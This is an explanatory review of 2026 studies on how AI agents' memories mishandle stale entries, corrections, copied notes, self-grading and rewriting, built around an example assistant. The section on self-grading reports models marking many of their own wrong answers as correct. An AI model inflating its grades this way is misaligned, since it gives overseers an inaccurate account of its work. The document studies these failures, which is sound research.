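When Hu and Ramachandran gave four models a plain stale note, the smallest followed it 19% of the time and the others never did. The researchers then made the note look more current in three steps. By the last step, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest did every time.

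To separate the causes, they varied four features of the note independently:

- **Label:** whether the note appeared under a heading that marked it as notes.
- **Recency:** whether its date was older or newer than that of the current entry.
- **Authority:** whether its source was plain or sounded official.
- **Position:** whether it came last or first.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each scenario. The effect of a feature is the average rate at which the model follows the stale note in the eight versions where that feature has its misleading setting, minus the average rate in the other eight. The table gives these effects in percentage points.

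| Change to the stale note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Newer date than the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A newer date on the stale note misled the two larger models by far the most. They were misled much more often once the stale note was dated just one day after the current entry, and longer gaps added little. A separate check confirmed that the larger models read the dates correctly. They probably rely on dates more because they understand them better, which would also explain why accurate dates help them so much. However, Hu and Ramachandran did not isolate that ability from other differences between the models.

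The trend with model size is uneven. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was less sensitive to dates than the 0.6-billion one. Among Llama models, the effect was 6 points at 1 billion parameters, 53 at 3 billion and 41 at 8 billion. The study included no model above 8 billion parameters, so it does not show that the largest commercial models are the easiest to mislead.

The position row is consistent with Murshed's finding. The two larger models were less likely to follow the stale note when it came first, which means they were biased towards whatever came last.

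Labels partly protect against a wrong date. Restoring the notes label eliminated the one-day jump. Marking the current entry as authoritative also cut reliance on the stale note by 42 points for the 4-billion model and 33 for the 8-billion model, with little or no effect on the two smaller models. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source did little and sometimes made things worse, perhaps because the stale note was the newest item. A system can apply such marks only if it can identify the authoritative entry. For Dana's assistant, that would mean recording that the correction came from Dana and the Friday log from the assistant itself.

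### When nobody says that the old entry is wrong

In all these tests, the two entries explicitly gave different values for the same thing. But often a later message makes an earlier one outdated without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such scenarios, each hidden in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg.

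In some scenarios both messages concern the same attribute, such as a user who lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the others, as with the broken leg, a change in one attribute undermines another. Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario:

- **State resolution** asks directly whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
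- **Premise resistance** takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The model should challenge the assumption.
- **Implicit policy adaptation** makes an ordinary request that depends on the change, such as a plan for this week's commute.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for conflicts about one attribute and the second is for linked attributes. LightMem is a memory system, run here on GPT-4o-mini. The other rows are models that read the conversation history directly.

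| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

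Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models Chao and colleagues tested, at 55.2%. It usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but accepted the same belief when a question assumed it was true. The false-premise scores may be a little harsh, since someone with a broken leg could still want a maintenance plan for their bike. Some of the links between new evidence and outdated beliefs are also debatable, such as a scenario in which a scorpion in the user's boot is supposed to show that they no longer live in Portland.

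The gap between direct questions and ordinary requests is harder to dismiss, because both depend on the same change. Search was not LightMem's only problem. Its search returned the new evidence for 67.8% of ordinary requests, but LightMem still failed on 78.6% of the requests where it had that evidence. CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues that decides which entries still hold when new information arrives, scored 68.0% overall.

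*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested other 2026 models by adapting the linked-attribute scenarios to an agent that rejoins a team after four colleagues have changed the plan. With ordinary stored memory, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22.1%. These scores are not comparable with the 55.2%, because the task is different, but they show how widely models still vary.

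Simple, explicit updates are no longer hard for strong models. Guo and colleagues changed one value 256 times in a single prompt, and GPT-5 and Gemini gave the current value in all 36 trials. Long chains of dependent changes remain difficult. In logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, although nine of Opus's replies ran out of space. Both answered all 40 questions correctly when given a snapshot of the final state. They had trouble working out the current state from the log, which is a different problem from choosing between an old entry and its correction.

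A model can also notice a conflict and still respond poorly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting memories where none clearly overrides the others. The models were better at describing the conflict than at expressing uncertainty or asking the question that would settle it. If Dana's two messages about the room had no dates, for example, the model should ask Dana.

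### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Two open models gave outdated answers even though the current value was still available inside them. Guo and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the current value from the model's internal numbers. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, out of 21 candidates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 82.2%. With shuffled labels, it was only 3.2–6.4%.

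The better-supported explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its text when it produces the next word. In a simplified one-layer model, Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of copying a value equals the attention on it. If the current value has attention score c and the old one has score o, then

P(current) / P(old) = e^((c − o)/T)

where T controls how strongly a difference in scores matters. Equal scores give each value the same chance. If c exceeds o by exactly T, the current value wins 73% of the time. As with similarity search, the formula has no term for which value is true. Position affects the scores, but because of how these models encode position, the nearer value does not always score higher.

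Experiments on the internals of real models support this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it succeeded. Guo and colleagues then shifted attention towards the current value and corrected 395 of Llama-3.1-8B's 467 old-value errors without making any correct answers wrong. A simpler version of the method corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. The method requires knowing the current value beforehand, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a fix. Most of these conversations contained several old values, and there is less evidence for cases with one old entry and one new one.

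Chao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3.5, where attention to the newer conversation was relatively higher when the answer was correct. This is only a correlation, based on at most 20 cases per group. None of these studies made such measurements on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, so it is a guess that their errors have the same cause.

The problem seems to concern conflicting text in general. Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The three smaller models followed it more often when it was presented as a document than as a memory, and the largest showed no clear difference. These results give little support to Lin and colleagues' suggestion that agents assume their own memory is accurate.

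The role of training knowledge is still unclear. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) suggests that older facts have a stronger influence because they appeared more often in training, but it tests this only indirectly. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated two earlier studies that disagreed about whether facts that change over time are harder to update than fixed ones. Each result held in its original setting but not in the other study's. Training knowledge cannot be the only cause, because Hu and Ramachandran's models also chose the wrong room when no room was more familiar than another. Poikarayil and colleagues propose testing the role of training knowledge directly by repeating their swap with unfamiliar names, or with the true fact as the newer statement.

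## Does a language model treat repetition as evidence?

Copies of a mistake can crowd its correction out of the search results. Even if the correction is retrieved, the model may see three entries that list the wrong room, 204, and one that lists the right room, 310. How much the three-to-one count should matter depends on where the three entries came from.

### What repeated reports should count for

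Suppose the meeting must be in one of the two rooms, and both are equally likely to begin with. Each report of Room 204 comes from a source that is right 70% of the time, and Dana's correction is 90% reliable. A report of 204 is then 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if the meeting really is in 204. The correction is 0.9/0.1, or 9, times as likely if the meeting is in 310. These ratios multiply if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. With n independent reports of 204,

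odds of 204 against 310 = 2.33^n / 9

With three independent reports, the odds that the meeting is in 204 are 12.7 to 9, which is a 59% chance. A reader would therefore be narrowly justified in siding with the majority.

If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would exist whether or not the first was right, so they add no evidence. The odds of 204 are then 2.33 to 9, or a 21% chance. Dana's assistant misread one invitation and repeated the result in two later notes, so 21% is the right figure for its store.

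Reports can also be partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact weight several reports should get when the source can be wrong and each report can misstate it. For example, the invitation might be right 81% of the time and the assistant might read it correctly 82% of the time. Each reading then gives the right room 70% of the time, but three readings of the same invitation share any error in it. The table applies the paper's weights to Dana's store.

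| Origin of the three entries for Room 204 | Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Chance of 204 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated sources | 0 | 3 | 59% |
| Three readings of one invitation, each 82% accurate | 0.3 | 1.67 | 31% |
| Three readings of one invitation, each 91% accurate | 0.6 | 1.27 | 24% |
| One reading, copied twice | 1 | 1 | 21% |

For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, k reports with correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, any number of reports is worth no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent reports.

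A correction often deserves more weight than another report, because the person who wrote it knew about the earlier value and rejected it. The reasoning above doesn't account for this, since it counts the correction as one more report.

### When the entries disagree

Two 2024 studies, by Xie and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, found that models given conflicting documents tend to follow the majority. But a majority usually contains both more sources and more repeated text, and either could have caused the effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated the effect of repetition from the effect of having more sources.

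Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one value, and the model had to choose between the two values. They then labelled each table with a source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Eleven of the 13 models preferred values from government agencies and newspapers to values from private individuals and social media users.

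Next, they paired a value from a government agency with a conflicting value from social media, and added support for the social media value in three ways. The table shows the average shift in the models' preference for each.

| Support for the social media value | Shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
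| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

Printing the table twice made all 13 models prefer the social media value, even when both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government value. The amount of text supporting each value therefore mattered much more than the number of users it came from.

The simplified attention model described earlier, in which a value's chance of being copied equals the attention on it, may explain this. If attention on identical copies adds up, three copies of the wrong value and one correction, all with equal scores, would give the wrong value a 75% chance of being copied. A second name on the same table adds no copy, which fits the small shift in the last row. Schuster and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so this is only a possible explanation.

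Their repeated tables were identical, whereas an agent usually words each note differently. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested reworded repetition with 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and paragraphs from web pages on both sides. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that opposed its initial answer, either distinct documents or rewordings of a single one.

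DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6% of cases with distinct documents and 76.5% with paraphrases. The other three models also changed their answers more often with paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. With only one or two documents, however, distinct documents were more effective at changing answers. When Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer, it did so after an average of 1.27 distinct documents or 1.67 paraphrases.

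A weakness of this comparison is that a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were raw web text, often of poor quality. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models favour text written by language models, so the rewriting may account for part of the gap. Rewriting the distinct documents in the same way would have settled this.

Naphade's results are also less worrying when the context contains a conflict, as it does when a reader sees both a mistake and its correction. In a further test, each model started with one document on each side before receiving more. The models then changed their answers less often, and paraphrases had less influence. Distinct documents now influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models.

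Step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But Naphade asked for the reasoning only after the model had given its first answer, so this is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

### When nothing contradicts the entry

Repetition has a much smaller effect when the model only has to find an answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) tested four models on 1,900 questions about fictional events, using documents with no conflicting claims. The models received one document that supported the answer, several copies or paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres, such as news reports and blogs. The table shows the share of correct answers.

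| Documents shown | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five identical copies | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five documents from different genres | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Only the smallest model was more accurate with repetition than with the original document alone. Two or three identical copies raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 points, but the gain disappeared with more copies. Paraphrases produced a similar gain at every number tested.

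Repetition also seems to help when each version has lost some detail. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 72.6% of questions correctly with the original, 66.9% with one paraphrase, and 71.6% with five, probably because one paraphrase keeps a detail that another drops or blurs. Agents' notes are rewritten too, so several versions of a correct fact might be more useful than one.

Five texts in different genres led to 17–47% more correct answers than five identical copies, but some genres were easier for the models to use. Given only an encyclopedia article, the 8-billion-parameter model answered about 85% of questions correctly, compared with 62% for a social media post. Every set of five genres included an encyclopedia article, which could explain much of the gain, so the result does not show that the models recognised independent support.

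The results differ when a model has to judge whether a claim is true. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, each backed by one or more news reports. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the claims. The models had no way to know the truth, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims.

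| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Seeing three copies of a report made the two small models much more likely to believe it. Gemini 2.5 Flash already believed almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of belief rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. All four results are compatible with Ross and colleagues' findings, because a question such as "Which room is the meeting in?" implies that the text contains the answer, so the model has to extract it rather than decide whether to believe it.

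The small models accepted fewer claims when given ten copies than when given three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% of claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Metales and colleagues did not establish the cause.

The copies also carried the names of different invented outlets. When all three carried the same outlet's name, acceptance fell from 71% to 0% for Llama 3.2 and from 90% to 62% for phi4. An agent's notes have a single author, so labelling them with that author might reduce the effect in some small models. But the notes usually differ in wording, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently.

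### How newer models weigh copies

Several newer models respond much more to separate evidence than to repetition, at least when the prompt explains where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured this in 300 closely matched scenarios about disputed facts, such as an object's location. They first repeated one report, then had a second messenger pass on the same evidence, and finally gave the second messenger separate evidence. The table shows how much each step raised the rate at which models chose the supported answer, in percentage points.

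| Model | Repeated report | Second messenger, same evidence | Second messenger, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave repetition some weight even though it could usually identify a copy when asked, correctly answering 97% of questions about the origins of the messages. GPT-6 Sol instead chose an answer less often after a repeated report, which is also a mistake if a copy should add nothing.

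These figures depend on what other information the model can use. In another part of the benchmark, where the sources' track records also varied, separate evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points, while changing a source's track record moved them by 94 points.

Shao and colleagues compared models' answers with the exact probabilities. Each of their 2,976 cases contained three reports from each of two sources. The prompt gave the reports' reliability, the correlation between reports from the same source, and the source of each report. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

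Other models did far worse. When three reports were fully dependent, and so worth only one independent report, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as about 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. A reader that gave Dana's three copied entries Haiku's weight, and weighed her correction properly, would put the chance of Room 204 at 57% instead of 21%. With Gemma's weight, the figure would be 92%. GPT-6 Luna instead made too little use of the reports and stayed too close to the starting odds.

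The accurate models could reason before they answered, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the test can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting. The test also supplied numbers that memory stores rarely contain. An entry such as "Ordered coffee for the budget meeting in Room 204" doesn't show that the room came from Monday's note, so even a model that weighs copies perfectly might count it as new evidence.

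### What instructions and training can change

Schuster and colleagues tried the easiest remedy, which was to instruct models to identify the sources behind each answer, judge their credibility, and not let mere repetition influence the choice. This weakened the bias toward repeated claims, but in most cases it did not fully restore the models' original preferences among sources.

A stronger warning can make a model reject true claims as well as false ones. Metales and colleagues added a note to the three copies saying that they were all reprints of one wire story. The note barely changed the responses of Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. It had accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single unlabelled report, so it was not counting the three copies as one report, and it apparently took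 the note as a reason to distrust them.

Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. They measured error as the average squared difference between a model's probability and the correct one, so 0 is perfect. The instruction cut Haiku's error from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were fully dependent, but raised it from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent, because the model ignored real evidence. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their error on independent reports rose from almost nothing to 0.044.

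A gentler note that copies add nothing, but that separate reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to the four commercial models in the test. But it helped Haiku much less with fully dependent reports, lowering the error by 0.003 instead of 0.030. A blanket rule to count each source once is therefore a good choice only when the model overcounts and the store is full of copies.

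Training can reduce the bias further. Schuster and colleagues started with two versions of Gemma-3-4B. The teacher stayed fixed and always saw the conflict without repetition. The student saw it both with and without repetition, and they trained it to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The second term teaches the student to answer as if the repeated table appeared only once, and the first preserves its other preferences. The training data covered 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users.

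When the prompt also told the model to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6 (a 79.2% reduction) in conflicts between a government agency and an unnamed source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In conflicts between the government and social media, the effect fell by 78.3%.

These are large improvements on sources that the model had not seen in training, but they come from one small model in a two-choice test. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it teaches the model to ignore repeated text rather than to recognise independent sources. After training, two users with separate tables moved the model about as little as two users who shared a table. An effect that small is appropriate if one user copied the other, but the model should move more if both checked the fact for themselves.

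### When following the majority is reasonable

A majority is useful when independent sources of similar reliability report on the same fact at the same time. If each source is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. But if four of the five reports are copies of the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Asking a model the same question several times gives only partly independent answers. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that separate samples for a fixed prompt are independent, but samples that branch from a shared line of reasoning are not. Even separate samples share the prompt and the model, so if the prompt includes an invitation with the wrong room on it, five careful readings will all give the wrong room.

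*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weaker evidence than their separate accuracies suggest.

A reader is also more likely to accept a mistake if it uses the same model that made it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested 12 models in over ten million trials and found that the models more readily adopted wrong answers they were already inclined to give. If the model that misread Dana's invitation also reads the store, it may find Room 204 more plausible than another model would.

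Groups of agents can settle on a false memory in this way. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested agents for the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory of a checkable fact. Nearly all the agents were highly vulnerable, especially in role-based narratives and on ambiguous or specialised subjects. The number of false entries also matters. In tests of shared memory, agents adopted the false value alone 15% of the time when there was one false belief beside a true one, and 42% of the time when there were three or more.

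Even a majority of independent and accurate reports can mislead an agent after an update. If three colleagues each checked in March and found that a meeting was in room 204, and the building manager moved it to 310 in April, the March reports are out of date. The agent should therefore use the newest report, however many older entries contradict it.

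## How does one mistake become many entries?

Dana's assistant turned one misread invitation into three wrong entries without an attacker's involvement. It wrote the second and third because it had acted on the first, and some mistakes can lead to much longer chains of wrong entries.

### How acting on a mistake hides the evidence against it

Suppose Dana's assistant normally books rooms with a software tool. On Monday morning the tool is overloaded for a few minutes and doesn't respond.

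| Day | What the assistant does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tries the tool three times and gets three timeouts | The booking tool is broken. |
| Tuesday | Finds Monday's entry and emails the building manager instead | Booked a room by email because the booking tool is broken. |
| Wednesday | Finds both entries and sends another email | Booking tool still broken, booked by email again. |
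| Thursday | Sums up the week's notes as a rule | Always book rooms by email. |

The tool was working again by Monday afternoon, but the assistant never tried it again. By Thursday, its memory held four entries against using the tool, and only Monday's was based on an attempt to use it.

This example is adapted from *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls the pattern self-reinforcing error. In the paper's account, the error starts when an agent stores a conclusion instead of what it observed. Three timeouts could mean that the tool is broken or only that it is busy, but the agent records only that it is broken. It then has no reason to test whether the tool was just busy, and whatever it does instead produces more records that fit the stored conclusion.

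Like the copied reports of Room 204, Tuesday's and Wednesday's notes add no evidence, because the assistant would have written them whether or not the tool worked. But a model that reads "still broken" could easily mistake it for a new observation.

The number of copies depends on how often the agent checks. Suppose that whenever the assistant needs a room, it retries the tool with probability r, and otherwise sends an email and writes another note. The average number of notes it writes before its first retry is

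(1 − r) / r

If r, the chance that the assistant retries the tool each time, is 50%, it adds one note on average before retrying. If r is 5%, it adds 19 on average, which makes 20 wrong entries including Monday's. When the retry succeeds, the assistant stores one correction, which the 20 wrong entries can then crowd out of the search results. Retries may also become rarer as the notes pile up. If r starts at 50% and halves with every note, there is a 29% chance that the assistant never tries the tool again.

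Many mistakes don't multiply this way. If the assistant wrongly sends a colleague to Room 204, the colleague finds the wrong meeting and will probably complain. Nobody complains about the mistake with the booking tool, because booking by email works.

Even a successful retry may not correct the memory for long. Liao and colleagues point out that replacing "failed" with "operational" swaps one firm conclusion for another, which the next temporary error will reverse. They propose storing several possible explanations, each with a probability, so that the agent can see a reason to try again. Their two benchmarks, on long conversations and household tasks, measure how well an agent performs and do not count the copies of an error. The argument that this loop can occur is convincing, but how often real agents get caught in it is unknown.

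### When the agent grades its own work

An agent that grades its own work can also record a mistake as a success, because outside tests there is rarely an answer key. Asadolahi and colleagues found that on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%, although the method for determining the right answers was not the same for all three.

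They also measured the consequences in the database agent whose accuracy rose when they lowered its inflated grades. For each of 1,534 questions, this agent retrieved four similar past tasks with their grades, then wrote, graded and saved a database query. It approved 90% of its correct queries, but also 76% of its wrong ones. It failed on 32% of questions when none of the four retrieved tasks contained a wrong query it had approved, and on 61% when all four did.

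Asadolahi and colleagues turned these figures into a model of the loop. Let p be the share of approved entries that are wrong. The agent's failure rate is then roughly

e = 0.32 + 0.38p

and the share of wrong entries among those it newly approves is

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

If the agent starts with no wrong entries, e is 0.32 and the share is 28%. Putting 28% back in as p gives 39%, the next round gives 43%, and the share settles at 45%. The share in the real run was 42%, so the model fits well.

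The share of wrong entries levels off because the agent still answers many questions correctly when shown bad examples. With the other figures unchanged, the slope would have to be 0.68 instead of 0.38 before wrong entries filled the whole store.

The loop seems to have taken away most of the benefit that a clean memory would have given the agent, but it did not leave the agent with more mistakes than it would have made anyway. With the loop, 42% of entries were wrong, compared with 28% for an imaginary agent that sees only correct examples. A fairer comparison is the agent without memory, which failed on 47.6% of questions. If the same grader had approved its work, 43% of the approved entries would have been wrong. The benefit of a clean memory may be smaller than the 28% suggests, because questions that bring up only correct examples may be easier, though the pattern held at each of three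 difficulty levels.

Asking another model to check the answers does little to break the loop if both models make similar mistakes. In the store of Haiku's factual answers, the correlation between grade and truth was 0.22. Adjusting the grades with GPT-5.4's verdicts raised it only to 0.32. When three models from the GPT-5.4 family all agreed, they were right 21% of the time. Checking the answers against retrieved documents raised the correlation to 0.81.

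The database agent had no documents to check against, so Asadolahi and colleagues looked for other signs of error in its saved queries. They flagged a query if it crashed, gave unstable results, returned nothing, or filtered on a name that was not in the question. They take such a name as a sign that the agent copied it from an earlier, wrong task. Of the flagged entries, 90% were wrong, compared with 46% of all entries.

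### How rewriting creates new errors

Many agents also consolidate their memory, which means rewriting raw records into summaries, rules or merged facts. Thursday's rule about email is an example. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether consolidation does damage even when the records are sound.

Their main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses six types of puzzles in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. GPT-5.4 received the puzzles one at a time with correct solutions and updated a store of written strategies after each one. After 400 updates, it used the store to solve new puzzles of the same types. Zhang and colleagues then restricted what an update could do.

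| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions as they were | 76.6% |

The model scored 38.6% without any memory, so every version of the store helped. But the versions that turned solutions into strategies all scored lower than simply keeping the solutions.

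Zhang and colleagues call editing existing entries the most damaging single step. The table supports this only weakly, because banning edits raised the score by 6.8 points, which is equal to the standard deviation of the score with edits over ten runs. Hiding the earlier entries added another 20 points. A flawed strategy apparently influences the model's next one, much as Monday's entry led to Tuesday's note. Hiding the earlier entries no longer helped when updates were less frequent, at one every eight puzzles. Letting the model delete entries helped in both settings.

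The last gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, could mean that the model loses some information the first time it rewrites a solution, though it may lose little more than the program code. The 76.6% comes from solutions stored as code. When Zhang and colleagues stored them in ordinary language, the model scored 70.4%.

Rewriting can also remove the condition under which a lesson applies. In a simulated household, such lessons misled the agent when they carried over between tasks that involved only moving an object and tasks that involved cleaning it first. In the puzzle test, a model often merged strategies for different types of puzzle when it had to consolidate at every step, but it could keep the types separate when it was allowed to leave records unchanged. A single bad entry can do harm. In a simulated online shop, deleting one stored procedure raised the success rate because that procedure had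 kept the agent clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something.

GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory. After ten rounds of memory updates based on the correct solutions to those same puzzles, it solved only 10 of them. This overstates the damage, because Zhang and colleagues picked puzzles the model had just solved, and it would not solve them all every time even without memory. When they repeated the test ten times on a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

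Stronger models had similar trouble when they had full control over their memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to a peak of 58% and then to 48%. Each peak is the best of several scores on only 50 puzzles, so it is partly due to luck, and the true declines are probably smaller.

To test other explanations for the fall in accuracy, Zhang and colleagues also filled the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles. This lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so length alone does not explain the fall. They then had a program search for better instructions to go with a damaged store, leaving its faulty entries unchanged. The best instructions raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The model relied less on the entries because it was told to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and to ignore any that conflicted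 with its own reasoning.

The missing conditions may matter most for corrections. Tuesday's note gives the broken tool as the reason for using email, so news that the tool works directly contradicts it. The rule "Always book rooms by email" omits that reason, so a search for entries about the tool may not return it. The rule can also lose the record of its source, and it can remain after the agent deletes the notes it was based on.

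### How long a wrong claim survives

Some agents keep a single running summary and rewrite all of it after every step. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) traces two false claims through such a summary. According to the summary, the agent was in a bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

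That claim survived repeated observations of an empty pot. It then became vague and disappeared, but the summary never described the pot as empty. The location became wrong again after it was corrected, even though the agent was still in the kitchen. A correction can therefore fail even when the store holds only one text and the agent doesn't need to search it.

Choi and colleagues chose this run after the fact, and their models had at most about 3 billion parameters, so the run shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

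Jiang and colleagues planted 133 plausible wrong values, one at a time, in the memory of an assistant that merges new records into related old ones. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same entries without changing any facts.

At the end of the conversation, 80% of these distortions were still in the store. The search returned an affected entry every time, and the assistant answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% after the harmless edits. In 97% of the wrong answers, it cited the affected entry as evidence. Removing a fact did less damage. In the 130 cases where Jiang and colleagues did this, 28% of the answers were wrong, compared with 3% for the control.

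A distorted entry raised the failure rate by 10 points if another entry or a stored image still supported the right answer, and by 68 points if nothing else did. An agent that copies its mistake into related entries may lose that support, but Jiang and colleagues never planted the same error twice, so they did not test this.

Jiang and colleagues also had the assistant check its answers against its memory. It found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the distortion cases, because the false entry supported the false answer.

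### Whether wrong entries grow in number

There is less evidence that mistakes multiply. Choi and colleagues followed one summary and Jiang and colleagues planted each error once, so neither test shows one mistake becoming many.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to counting the entries that one mistake produces. Their agent worked through 15 tasks in a simulated science lab and built its memory either from all the tasks so far or from the current one alone. A judging model labelled the entries. When the agent combined the tasks, it accumulated overgeneralised entries about 5 times as fast and worthless ones about 20 times as fast, and both gaps widened throughout. But combining the tasks also gave it more material to process, so it would probably have written more bad entries even at the same error rate. The labels also don't show whether any of these entries were copies of one mistake.

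There is better evidence that agents multiply entries in general. In the puzzle test with eight puzzles per update, the model wrote 4.83 times as many entries when it could not see the earlier ones. Khan and Lipizzi's travel assistant also could not see its earlier entries, and it saved the same true constraint up to four times. This process does not depend on whether an entry is true, so false entries should multiply in the same way.

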